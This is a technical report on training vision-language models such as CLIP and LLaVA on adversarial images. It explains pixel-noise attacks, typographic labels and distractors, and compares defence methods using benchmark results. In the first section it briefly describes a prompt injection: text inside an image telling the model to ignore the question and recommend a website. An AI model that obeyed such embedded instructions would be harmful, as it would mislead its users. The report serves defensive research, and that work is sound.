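# Training vision-language models on adversarial images to resist visual deception

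## How images deceive vision-language models, and what training on them means

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, or that scores how well an image and a text match. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about documents, moderate content and interpret medical scans. Whoever controls the image can often steer the answer. A faint change to the pixels, or a wrong word stuck on an object, may be enough to make the model describe something that is not there. One defence is to produce such images deliberately and train the model to answer correctly on them. Fu's (2026) survey, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, covers this defence alongside methods that update the model while it is in use and methods that clean up the image or its features without any training. Fu cautions that training on such images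 takes a great deal of computation and may not protect against every attack.

### From pixels to an answer

Many VLMs process images with the vision encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). The vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers). CLIP's other network, the text encoder, turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N captions, which form N × N possible pairs, only N of them real. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of the real pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 real pairs, so each step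 included over a billion false ones.

CLIP can then classify images without a fixed list of categories. A user writes candidate labels, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's. It matched the accuracy of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP had learned to read text in images, which is useful but means that misleading text in an image can deceive it.

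CLIP by itself only matches images with text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a model that converses about images, by joining CLIP's vision encoder to a language model called Vicuna. The encoder turns an image into a grid of feature vectors Z. A projection matrix W converts them into H = W · Z, a sequence of vectors in the same space that Vicuna uses for words. Vicuna receives this sequence with the user's question and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on the image, the question and the answer so far. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the single matrix with a small two-layer network (*StableLLaVA*, 2023).

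Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, leaving the vision encoder unchanged throughout. They first adjusted only W, on 595,000 captioned images, and then W and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about images with suitable responses. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook-style account, still presents this arrangement as the minimal template for a VLM of this type.

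The language model has access to the image only through the encoder's output, so an error there affects everything downstream. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) exploits this by computing the changes to the image from the vision encoder alone, without running calculations back through the much larger language model. Not all current VLMs use CLIP (Qwen3-VL, an open model from 2025, uses an encoder called SigLIP-2), but the path from encoder through projection to language model is the same.

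### One photograph, five deceptions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, without changing the right answer. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, the alteration must be small, and the original and altered images may look identical to a person. In this report, the term also covers visible alterations that leave the right answer unchanged.

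Take a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps, and the question "What animal is this?"

An attacker can add optimised noise to an image. For every pixel, the attacker calculates which direction of change makes the wrong answer more likely, then shifts the pixel slightly that way. The shift is limited by the perturbation budget, ε. At ε = 4/255, no pixel value moves by more than 1.6% of its full range. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked a photograph of a dog within that budget, and Qwen3-VL described a tabby cat lying on the steps. The description still included the stone and the sunlight from the photograph, which made the error quite plausible.

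The direction of the noise matters far more than its amount. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) covered images of handwritten digits in random noise until a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half correctly. The same network classified none correctly when the images had much smaller changes optimised against it. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) measured the average similarity between CLIP's vectors for each image and its correct label, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Image noise aimed at the labels cut the average from 0.285 to 0.120.

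People can see the other deceptions in the image. In a typographic attack, someone props a card reading "CAT" against the dog, and the model answers with the word on the card instead of naming the animal. An embedded instruction is text that gives the model a command, such as a line along the bottom of the photograph telling it to ignore the question and recommend a certain website. A model that obeys may still have recognised the dog. The attacker could also add distractors, such as a scratching post and a bowl labelled with a cat food brand, which make "cat" a likelier guess from the surroundings without changing the dog.

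The fifth deception requires a chart instead of the photograph. Suppose a town has 5,200 registered dogs and 5,000 registered cats. On a bar chart whose axis starts at zero, the bars look nearly equal. If the axis starts at 4,900, the dog bar is three times as high as the cat bar. The printed numbers are still correct and the right answer is still "4% more dogs", but a model that compares bar heights will report a threefold difference.

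### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training shows a model an image with its right answer and adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent in between, who may alter the image before the model receives it. The goal becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

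Here x is an image, y is its right answer, and θ is the model's adjustable numbers. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. δ is a change to the image, S is the set of permitted changes, and 𝔼 is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts θ so that the model answers correctly despite these changes.

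Suppose S holds only three changes to the dog photograph, under which the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, the losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 3.0. Training adjusts the model to reduce the largest loss, 3.0. After the adjustment, a different change may be the worst, and the search begins again.

The formula carries over to VLMs with few changes. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies it to both CLIP and LLaVA. For CLIP, the inner search looks for noise that makes images match the wrong captions. LLaVA receives a question along with the image, so the search looks for noise that leads the model to predict wrong next tokens in its answer. When the permitted changes are visible, it is easier to think of S as a list of allowed words, fonts and positions in the picture than as a limit on pixel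 values.

This formulation is attractive because it offers a guarantee that if the loss is low for every change in S, no change in S can fool the model. But the guarantee holds only if the search finds the worst change, and with a neural network nobody can check every possibility. Mądry and colleagues tested how far to trust their search, a stepwise procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD), by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. It ended at nearly the same loss each time, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on the same gradient information would do much better. These results are good evidence that the search can be trusted for the small classifiers they studied, but weaker evidence for a VLM with billions of parameters.

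The guarantee also applies only within S. The card reading "CAT" changes thousands of pixels by far more than 4/255, so even perfect protection within that budget doesn't guarantee that a model will resist the card.

### Where the training images come from

Optimising images against the current model follows the formula most closely. The defender uses the model's internal calculations to find a harmful change to an image, then trains the model on the altered image. This suits pixel noise because each pixel value can be changed by small amounts.

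Misleading words and truncated axes are simpler to produce by rendering from a template. A program prints the wrong label on a photograph, varying the font, size and position, or redraws a chart from the same data with a different axis. It can produce any number of examples without access to the model, and the right answer is already known because the program doesn't change it. However, the program doesn't search for the worst case. A defender can get somewhat closer to it by rendering many variants of each image and keeping the one with the highest loss.

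An image-editing model can make changes that no simple template covers. Given the instruction "put a scratching post beside the dog", for example, it adds one with plausible light and shadow. *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) mentions earlier work in which a generative network removed objects from photographs to make question-answering models more robust. The risk is that the editor changes more than intended. If the scratching post hides half the dog, or the editor redraws the dog as a fox, the stored answer is wrong and training on it teaches the model the error.

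Even simple alterations to an image can change the correct answer to a question about it. Tang and colleagues point out that mirroring a photograph is harmless when the label is "car" but reverses the answer to "Is the car to the left or right of the trash can?", and that erasing a random patch can change the answer to any question beginning "How many".

The defender must also choose whether to prepare a fixed dataset before training or remake the examples during it. Adding adversarial examples with their right answers to the training data is broadly called adversarial data augmentation. Adversarial training is the form in which the defender makes fresh examples against the current model at every step. The difference is large for optimised noise, because noise that fooled an earlier version of the model may have no effect on the current one, so a fixed set becomes less useful as the model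 learns. A card with a wrong word on it does not depend on the model's parameters in this way, so a fixed set of such images stays useful for longer, though the model may learn the details of the template (always the same font, always the lower left corner) instead of the general lesson.

Training can combine examples prepared in advance with examples made along the way. Tang and colleagues prepared reworded questions once, before training, and remade the visual examples at every step of the adversarial phase. Remaking examples takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training.

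### From digit classifiers to VLMs

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in 2013, and were already training on them. They kept a pool of examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into a training set of handwritten digits. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a conventional method of preventing overfitting. They measured these errors on ordinary digits, and aimed more for a better classifier than a safer one. The optimisation they used was too slow for large-scale experiments.

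Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, removed that obstacle. Their fast gradient sign method uses a single gradient computation to find whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, then moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. This took little enough computation to repeat throughout training, with clean and attacked images weighted equally. Errors on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size instead left the error rate between 86% and 91%, so the improvement came from searching for harmful changes. When an attack did succeed, the improved network still gave its wrong answer with an average confidence of 81.4%.

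In 2017, Mądry and colleagues introduced a general objective for training on adversarial images and a stronger attack to train on. Their best digit classifier stayed more than 89% accurate under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy under attack was only 46%, an early sign that natural images would be much harder.

Researchers first applied adversarial training to models that combine vision and language in 2020. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe their work in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* as the first known large-scale effort. They aimed to improve scores on ordinary inputs rather than to defend against attacks, and they perturbed features that a separate network had extracted from the image, not the pixels. Their score on a standard question-answering test rose from 74.02 to 74.87.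 Tang and colleagues (2020) also altered features, but they measured resistance to attack as well. Accuracy rose by 1.84 percentage points on clean data and by 21.55 points on adversarial examples. Neither result is much evidence of how a model would handle an attacker who can only submit an image.

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) introduced TeCoA, a method for training CLIP to resist pixel attacks. It improved accuracy under attack by over 31 points on average across ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in training. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced a method that needs no labels and is intended for encoders used in larger VLMs. A year later, Wang and colleagues extended adversarial training to LLaVA's instruction stage, which they believe nobody had done before.

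Open models without such training remain easy to mislead. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that, at ε = 4/255, an attacker with full access to the model could make Qwen3-VL replace the main object with one the attacker chose in 38.2% of cases, and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.0%.

### The procedure

Whatever the attack, the defender's work has the same five steps.

1. Choose the permitted changes. For noise this may be a single number, such as 4/255. For misleading words it is a description: which words, how large, and whether they may cover the object in question.
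2. Make the examples, by optimisation, template or image editor, and decide whether to remake them as the model changes.
3. Check that the right answer still holds. Noise within a small budget rarely needs inspection. An edited scene does, by a person or by a separate model, and the check has to take in the question as well as the picture.
4. Train on the altered images with their right answers, usually mixed with clean ones. The proportion and timing matter: Tang and colleagues found that a mixture from beginning to end gave poor results on clean data, so they confined it to one period of training and finished on clean examples alone.
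5. Test on clean images and on attacked ones. The attacks should be new, and for optimised noise the tester must compute them against the finished model. Goodfellow and colleagues' network made errors on 19.6% of the examples built against its undefended predecessor and on 40.9% when the roles were reversed, so a score on borrowed attacks depends heavily on which model they came from.

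## Training the image encoder against small pixel changes

Most defences against pixel noise start with the vision encoder. The defender usually takes a pretrained CLIP model, leaves the text encoder unchanged and fine-tunes the vision encoder until noisy images produce useful vectors. The new encoder can then classify images by itself or replace the original inside a larger model such as LLaVA.

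The methods search for noise in much the same way but use different losses. The loss determines what the noise damages during training, and so what the encoder learns to preserve: an image's match with a class name, its match with a caption, or the vector it had before the attack.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The usual search is PGD, which Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and pulls back any pixel value that has gone too far. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, give the update rule, which in simplified notation is

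$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(x+\delta^{(t)})\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, δ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the noise after t steps, α is the step size and L is the loss. A common version of the procedure runs as follows.

1. Add a small amount of random noise to the image, within the budget.
2. Pass the image through the encoder and compute the loss and its gradient.
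3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The rule uses only the sign of the gradient, so values with a large effect and values with a small one move equally far.
4. Project: set any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

For example, one pixel on the dog's ear might have a red value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255. At ε = 4/255, the value can range from 116 to 124. Suppose the step size is 2/255 and the random start has raised the value to 121.

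| Step | Direction that raises the loss | Value after the move | Value after projection | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 123 | 123 | +3 |
| 2 | up | 125 | 124 | +4 |
| 3 | down | 122 | 122 | +2 |

The second step exceeds the budget by one, so the projection sets the value back to 124. The third step moves the value in the opposite direction, because all the other values in the image have changed too, and this has changed the gradient. The fast gradient sign method would have moved this pixel to the edge of the budget in a single step.

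An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and PGD changes them all at once. *Robust CLIP* uses ten steps of 1/255, two more than a value needs to cross the whole permitted range from −4/255 to +4/255.

The defender then updates the encoder once on the finished images, discards the noise and moves on to the next batch. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the encoder, so with ten steps, each update takes eleven such passes instead of one.

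### TeCoA: class names as text

TeCoA, the method from 2022, was the starting point for this work on CLIP. It turns each ImageNet label into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" and trains the vision encoder to match attacked images with the right sentence. The loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

where z is the attacked image, φ(z) is its vector, ψ(t_k) is the vector of the k-th label's sentence and t_y is the right sentence. ImageNet has K = 1,000 labels. PGD raises this loss by moving the image's vector away from the right sentence and towards the wrong ones. Training lowers it again. The text encoder doesn't change, so the sentences stay where they are.

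The original version trained a small encoder, ViT-B/32, for only ten epochs, or passes through ImageNet, with two PGD steps at ε = 1/255. The letter in the encoder's name gives the network's size (B for base, L for large, H for huge), and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it divides an image into. *Robust CLIP* repeats the method on ViT-L/14, the encoder in LLaVA, at 2/255 and 4/255, and the resulting encoders are called TeCoA2 and TeCoA4.

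TeCoA4 classified 44.3% of attacked ImageNet photographs correctly at ε = 4/255, while the original CLIP classified none correctly. But average accuracy on clean images from 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 54.2%. Accuracy at identifying the make and model of cars fell from 77.9% to 37.9%.

*Robust CLIP* offers two explanations. One is that training protects only the distinctions between ImageNet's labels. Those labels rarely separate one make of car from another, so the loss doesn't stop the encoder from losing such differences.

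Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector. Suppose the original encoder gives the dog photograph the vector (3, 4) and the fine-tuned one gives it (6, 8). Both vectors point the same way, so they have the same cosine similarity to any other vector, and TeCoA's loss is the same for both. But LLaVA's projection uses the whole vector, so it would pass a vector twice as long to the language model.

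### FARE: staying close to the original vector

FARE, the label-free method that *Robust CLIP* introduced in 2024, also does without the text encoder. It keeps a frozen copy of the original vision encoder and uses its output as the target:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

PGD searches for the noise that moves the image's vector furthest from its original position, and training adjusts the encoder to move the vector back. In the example above, the squared distance between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 25, so FARE penalises the change in length that TeCoA's loss does not measure. The unaltered image is one of the permitted versions z, so a loss near zero means the new encoder also gives clean images almost their original vectors. An existing LLaVA can therefore use the new encoder without retraining.

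The same reasoning limits how much the similarity scores used in zero-shot classification can change. If the new vector for an image is at distance d from the original vector φ_orig(x), its cosine similarity with any sentence changes by at most 2d/‖φ_orig(x)‖. For example, if the original vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, a new vector within 0.25 of it changes any similarity by at most 0.1.

Measurements on 500 ImageNet images agree with this account. Noise at 4/255 moved the original CLIP's vectors by an average squared distance of 903.8. FARE4's vectors under attack were 81.9 from the original CLIP's clean-image vectors. On clean images, TeCoA4's vectors were 292.7 from the original CLIP's, compared with 47.6 for FARE4's.

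The accuracy figures, in per cent, are less one-sided.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA2 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE2 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA4 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE4 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

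Outside ImageNet, FARE's main advantage is on clean images, where it is about seven points more accurate than TeCoA at either budget. Under attack at 4/255, FARE4 and TeCoA4 are nearly equal, and FARE2 is much less accurate than TeCoA2. On ImageNet, TeCoA4 is 11 points more accurate than FARE4 under attack because it was trained on the same labels used in the test. TeCoA is the better choice if the defender knows the categories in advance and has labelled images of them.

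The averages also obscure failures on individual datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 22.5% with TeCoA4 and to 18.3% with FARE4. On PCAM, a set of tissue images, FARE4 scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, which is chance level for two classes. The original CLIP did little better at 52.0%. An encoder that guesses can look robust because it has almost no classification ability for an attack to disrupt.

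### Richer text

FARE's loss treats all movements of an image's vector alike, whether they make a dog look like a cat or only change the apparent lighting. Waseda and colleagues argue that training noise should move an image away from everything it shows, and that a class name describes too little of that. They measured the average similarity between ImageNet images and their captions, which was 0.313 without noise. Noise aimed at the class name lowered it to 0.203, FARE's noise to 0.157, and noise that combined FARE's objective with the captions to 0.091.

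Their method, QT-AFT, trains on this last kind of noise. A captioning model first describes every photograph in up to 50 words, about the most that CLIP's text encoder accepts. The loss then adds a caption term to FARE's distance:

$$L_{\text{QT-AFT}} = \left\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\right\|_2^2 + \lambda\, L_{\text{caption}}$$

The caption term is high when the attacked image matches the other captions in the batch better than its own. The weight λ is 10.

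On the mid-sized encoder ViT-B/16, QT-AFT averaged 25.8% accuracy across 16 other datasets under attack at 4/255, compared with 22.4% for FARE and 21.8% for TeCoA. It also had the highest clean accuracy of the three, at 51.6%, compared with 50.3% for FARE and 43.3% for TeCoA. When the added term used class names instead of captions, accuracy under attack was 23.3%, so most of the 3.4-point gain over FARE came from the captions. With captions from a model a quarter the size, accuracy under attack was 24.7%.

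It is less clear which words in the captions help. Waseda and colleagues conclude that adjectives and adverbs matter, because removing them lowered accuracy under attack from 25.8% to 24.3%. But captions reduced to nouns alone, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%. Differences of about a point may be due as much to chance variation between training runs as to the types of words in the captions.

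On the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT averaged slightly below FARE under attack, 24.7% to 25.5%, but only because of PCAM, a set of two-class tissue images on which FARE scored 48.0% and QT-AFT 28.4%. Over the other 11 datasets, QT-AFT averaged 24.3% and FARE 23.5%. Captions therefore still seem to help the larger encoder slightly under attack. They help it more on clean images, where QT-AFT averaged 57.2% and FARE 54.5%.

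Semantic-aware fine-tuning (SAFT) also addresses the weakness of using a single sentence per class, but it enriches the class descriptions instead of captioning each image. Noise that works against only one phrasing is poor training material. Zhang and colleagues attacked images of six kinds of animal with noise aimed at the usual "a photo of a" sentence. Every image became less similar to that sentence, but only 64.8% became less similar to fuller descriptions of the animal, and some became more similar.

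SAFT uses a language model to describe what each class looks like, then keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name in CLIP's text space. This filter helps remove invented details. PGD changes the image's pixels to lower its average similarity to the five descriptions, and training adjusts the encoder to raise it. Average accuracy under attack was 35.4% with the filter and 33.6% without it.

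These experiments used a small encoder (ViT-B/32), a small training set (Tiny-ImageNet) and an attack budget of only 1/255 per pixel. Under a 100-step PGD attack, SAFT averaged 35.4% accuracy on 15 other datasets, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR, the best earlier method. Under AutoAttack, a stronger standard test, the averages were 30.1% and 28.9%, which reduced SAFT's lead from 3.9 points to 1.2.

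The ranking of TGA-ZSR, which guides training by the parts of the image that match the text, also depends heavily on the setting. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it scored 31.5% under attack, while FARE scored 17.9%. In Waseda and colleagues' experiments, which used ImageNet and a budget of 4/255, FARE led by 22.4% to 10.3%. Gains from separate papers therefore shouldn't be added together as though each method built on the one before.

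The most recent of these methods, from July 2026, is dual adversarial fine-tuning (DAFT). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, describe it as the first to use captions instead of class labels for adversarial training, although QT-AFT had already done so in 2025. The two methods have the same structure, a caption term plus FARE's distance, and differ in the caption term. DAFT compares the attacked image with only two captions, its own and the most similar wrong one in the batch:

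$$L_{\text{caption}} = \max\left(s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}} + 0.2,\; 0\right)$$

Here s is the cosine similarity between image and caption. If the right caption scores 0.25 and the wrong one 0.20, the loss is 0.15. The loss reaches zero only when the right caption scores at least 0.2 higher than the wrong one. When the researchers instead used the least similar caption as the wrong one, average accuracy under attack was only 0.2%, which they attribute to the loss reaching zero too early for the encoder to learn anything.

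They trained every method on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with human captions, and tested on 11 other datasets. DAFT averaged 38.9% accuracy at 2/255, compared with FARE's 37.7%, and 23.0% at 4/255, compared with 21.6%. On unaltered images, DAFT was slightly less accurate than FARE, at 57.4% compared with 58.3%. Its gains under attack were of similar size in captioning and question answering when the encoders were used in LLaVA. The caption term alone, without FARE's distance, reached only 33.7% at 2/255, so the distance contributes more of the protection than the captions.

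Class names worked much worse here than in the QT-AFT experiments. Combining them with FARE's distance lowered accuracy at 2/255 to 26.5%, whereas Waseda and colleagues had found a small improvement over FARE alone. This may be because COCO has 80 categories and ImageNet has 1,000, so training on COCO's labels protects fewer distinctions.

### ΔCLIP: attacked images from the start

All these methods repair an encoder that originally trained on clean images. Wang and colleagues, the group behind *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained a vision encoder on attacked images from the beginning. Their model, ΔCLIP, uses CLIP's own contrastive loss. For a batch of N images and captions, let s_ij be the cosine similarity between attacked image i and caption j, divided by a learned scaling factor. In simplified notation the loss is

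$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ki}}}\right]$$

The first term of the loss compares each image with all the captions, and the second compares each caption with all the images. The text encoder is trained on clean data beforehand and then stays fixed. The training images come from DataComp-1B, a collection gathered from the web, and the loss protects whatever their captions mention rather than a fixed list of classes.

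To keep the cost manageable, Wang and colleagues began with small images and few PGD steps.

| Stage | Image size in pixels | PGD steps | Budget | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | about 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | about 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | about 128 million |

The first stage contains 89% of the samples. Its images are smaller, so the encoder processes 64 patches per image, compared with 576 in the last stage. Training still took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI processors.

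ImageNet-A is a harder test than ImageNet because it consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP with different training data.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet-A, clean | ImageNet-A, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP L/14 | 75.5 | – | 70.8 | – |
| OpenAI CLIP L/14, 336 pixels | 76.6 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 |
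| OpenCLIP L/14 | 72.8 | – | 46.5 | – |
| TeCoA4 | 74.9 | 42.5 | 19.8 | 3.0 |
| FARE4 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 23.7 | 2.6 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 46.1 | 21.6 |

TeCoA4 and FARE4 lose almost no accuracy on clean ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A they score 51 and 47 points lower than CLIP L/14. Wang and colleagues suspect that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet fits the encoder too closely to that dataset. Under attack, the gap between ΔCLIP and these two models is widest on photographs of cars, where ΔCLIP scored 88.0% at 4/255, FARE4 12.7% and TeCoA4 8.5%.

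It is hard to tell how much of this comes from adversarial pretraining, because almost everything else differs too. ΔCLIP is a ViT-H/14, a larger network than the ViT-L/14 used by TeCoA4 and FARE4, and it processes images at 336 pixels instead of 224. It was trained on about 5.8 billion attacked images, while the other two were trained on about 2.6 million, from two epochs of ImageNet. Half its captions came from a captioning model, and it was also trained to generate captions. Its last training stage allowed pixel changes of up to 8/255, twice the test's limit, while TeCoA4 and FARE4 were trained only up to the test's limit of 4/255.

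The undefended models' results suggest how much the data alone can do. Without any adversarial training, OpenCLIP scored 46.5% on clean ImageNet-A, about the same as ΔCLIP. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tends to favour this test, so some of ΔCLIP's deficit against OpenAI's CLIP may have nothing to do with the defence. On clean cars, ΔCLIP's 91.7% is well above the 77.9% of OpenAI's CLIP L/14 but close to OpenCLIP's 89.6%. A fairer test of the method would take a clean ViT-H/14 with the same data and resolution, fine-tune it with FARE, and compare the result with ΔCLIP.

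The differences under attack are still too large to dismiss. Undefended encoders score zero at this attack budget, however good their training data. ΔCLIP's 17.5-point lead on ImageNet is also far beyond sampling error. Each group tested on 1,000 random images per dataset, and their figures for TeCoA4 (44.3% and 42.5%) and FARE4 (33.3% and 35.4%) differ by about two points.

Even so, ΔCLIP didn't overcome every weakness of the earlier encoders. On the EuroSAT satellite images, it scored 37.8% on clean images and 5.0% under attack, while FARE4 scored 11.1% under attack.

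### Choosing a method, budget and dataset

Most practitioners choose fine-tuning over pretraining because it takes far less computation. Two epochs of ImageNet with ten PGD steps take about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training, according to *Robust CLIP*. The two epochs process 2.6 million images with 11 passes each, or about 28 million passes, while CLIP's training processed 400 million images 32 times, or 12.8 billion. Adding captions takes little extra time per training step. DAFT, which uses captions, took 162 seconds per step on two A100 graphics processors, compared with 159 for FARE, which doesn't. However, anyone without human captions must first run a captioning model over the whole dataset.

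Pretraining is worth considering mainly for an organisation that would train its own encoder anyway. It also requires more work downstream. Wang and colleagues trained a new LLaVA for ΔCLIP, whereas a fine-tuned FARE encoder works with an existing LLaVA.

A larger training budget gives more protection but lowers clean accuracy. Raising it from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered FARE's clean accuracy on the 13 other datasets by 5.9 points and raised its accuracy under attack at 4/255 by 11.9 points. The smaller budget gives most of the benefit if the expected noise is also small, since the two encoders were less than three points apart under attack at 2/255. An even smaller budget leaves little margin against stronger attacks. A FARE encoder trained at 1/255 on the small ViT-B/32 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, close to the original encoder's 64.1%, but its accuracy was 38.0% under attack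 at 1/255 and 2.9% at 4/255.

The number of PGD steps needed depends on how long training lasts. Two to four steps were enough for ΔCLIP, which trained over billions of images, and *Robust CLIP* cites earlier work in which two or three were enough for ImageNet classifiers trained for 300 epochs. *Robust CLIP* itself trains for only two epochs and uses ten steps to compensate.

A comparison on the small encoder gives this choice some support. TeCoA reached 35.8% on ImageNet at 1/255 with two steps and ten epochs, and 53.2% with ten steps and two epochs, which takes roughly the same computation. Accuracy under attack on other datasets was 38.2% for both versions. A different group trained the second version with its own settings, so the number of steps may not explain the whole improvement.

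The choice of training images may matter more than the choice among recent losses. FARE4 from *Robust CLIP* was trained on ImageNet and averages 31.0% at 4/255 over the 11 datasets in the DAFT experiments. FARE trained on COCO, with the same type of encoder, budget and number of steps, averaged 21.6%. That gap is 9.4 points, whereas DAFT's captions raised the COCO average by only 1.4 points, to 23.0%. However, the two FARE results come from different papers and used different batch sizes. COCO is also much smaller than ImageNet, so the number of images may matter more than their content.

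A defender with a specialised task should therefore first check whether its images resemble the everyday scenes in ImageNet and COCO. Satellite photographs and tissue slides do not, and none of the encoders can be relied on for them. FARE is the easiest method to extend to such images because it needs neither labels nor captions. But it inherits the original encoder's mistakes, because it is trained only to match that encoder's vectors. The original CLIP was barely better than chance on PCAM, so even a perfect copy of its vectors would be no more useful there.

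## Training the whole model on attacked images

A defender can put a robust encoder into an otherwise ordinary VLM, either by swapping it into an existing model or by training a new projection and language model around it on clean images. The defender can also train the VLM itself on attacked images, using noise optimised to make it predict the wrong next words. In the experiments so far, training the VLM on attacked images has worked only for models that already had a robust encoder.

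### A robust encoder in an ordinary VLM

Wang and colleagues trained a LLaVA model on clean images, with their ΔCLIP as its image encoder, and called the result ΔLLaVA. On unaltered images from TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, its accuracy was 42.7%, compared with 37.0% for a LLaVA that used the original CLIP, 26.2% for one with FARE4 and 19.5% for one with TeCoA4. Reading depends on fine detail, which brief fine-tuning on ImageNet does little to preserve.

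ΔCLIP probably outperforms the original CLIP here because it processes images at 336 pixels, while the original processes them at 224. In a separate comparison with a 336-pixel CLIP, ΔLLaVA scored 45.1% on TextVQA and the undefended model scored 46.1%. With image size matched, the defence lowered the score by about a point, rather than raising it by six as in the first comparison.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made a more even comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They retrained FARE4 at 336 pixels and compared it with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder trained, like ΔCLIP, on attacked web images with their captions. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the original CLIP. The table gives average CIDEr scores, which measure how well generated captions agree with human ones, and average question-answering accuracy in per cent. The attack is APGD-Ensemble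 at 8/255, which runs PGD with automatic step sizes against several reference answers, then attacks the images that withstood it again using more precise arithmetic.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE4 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
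| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

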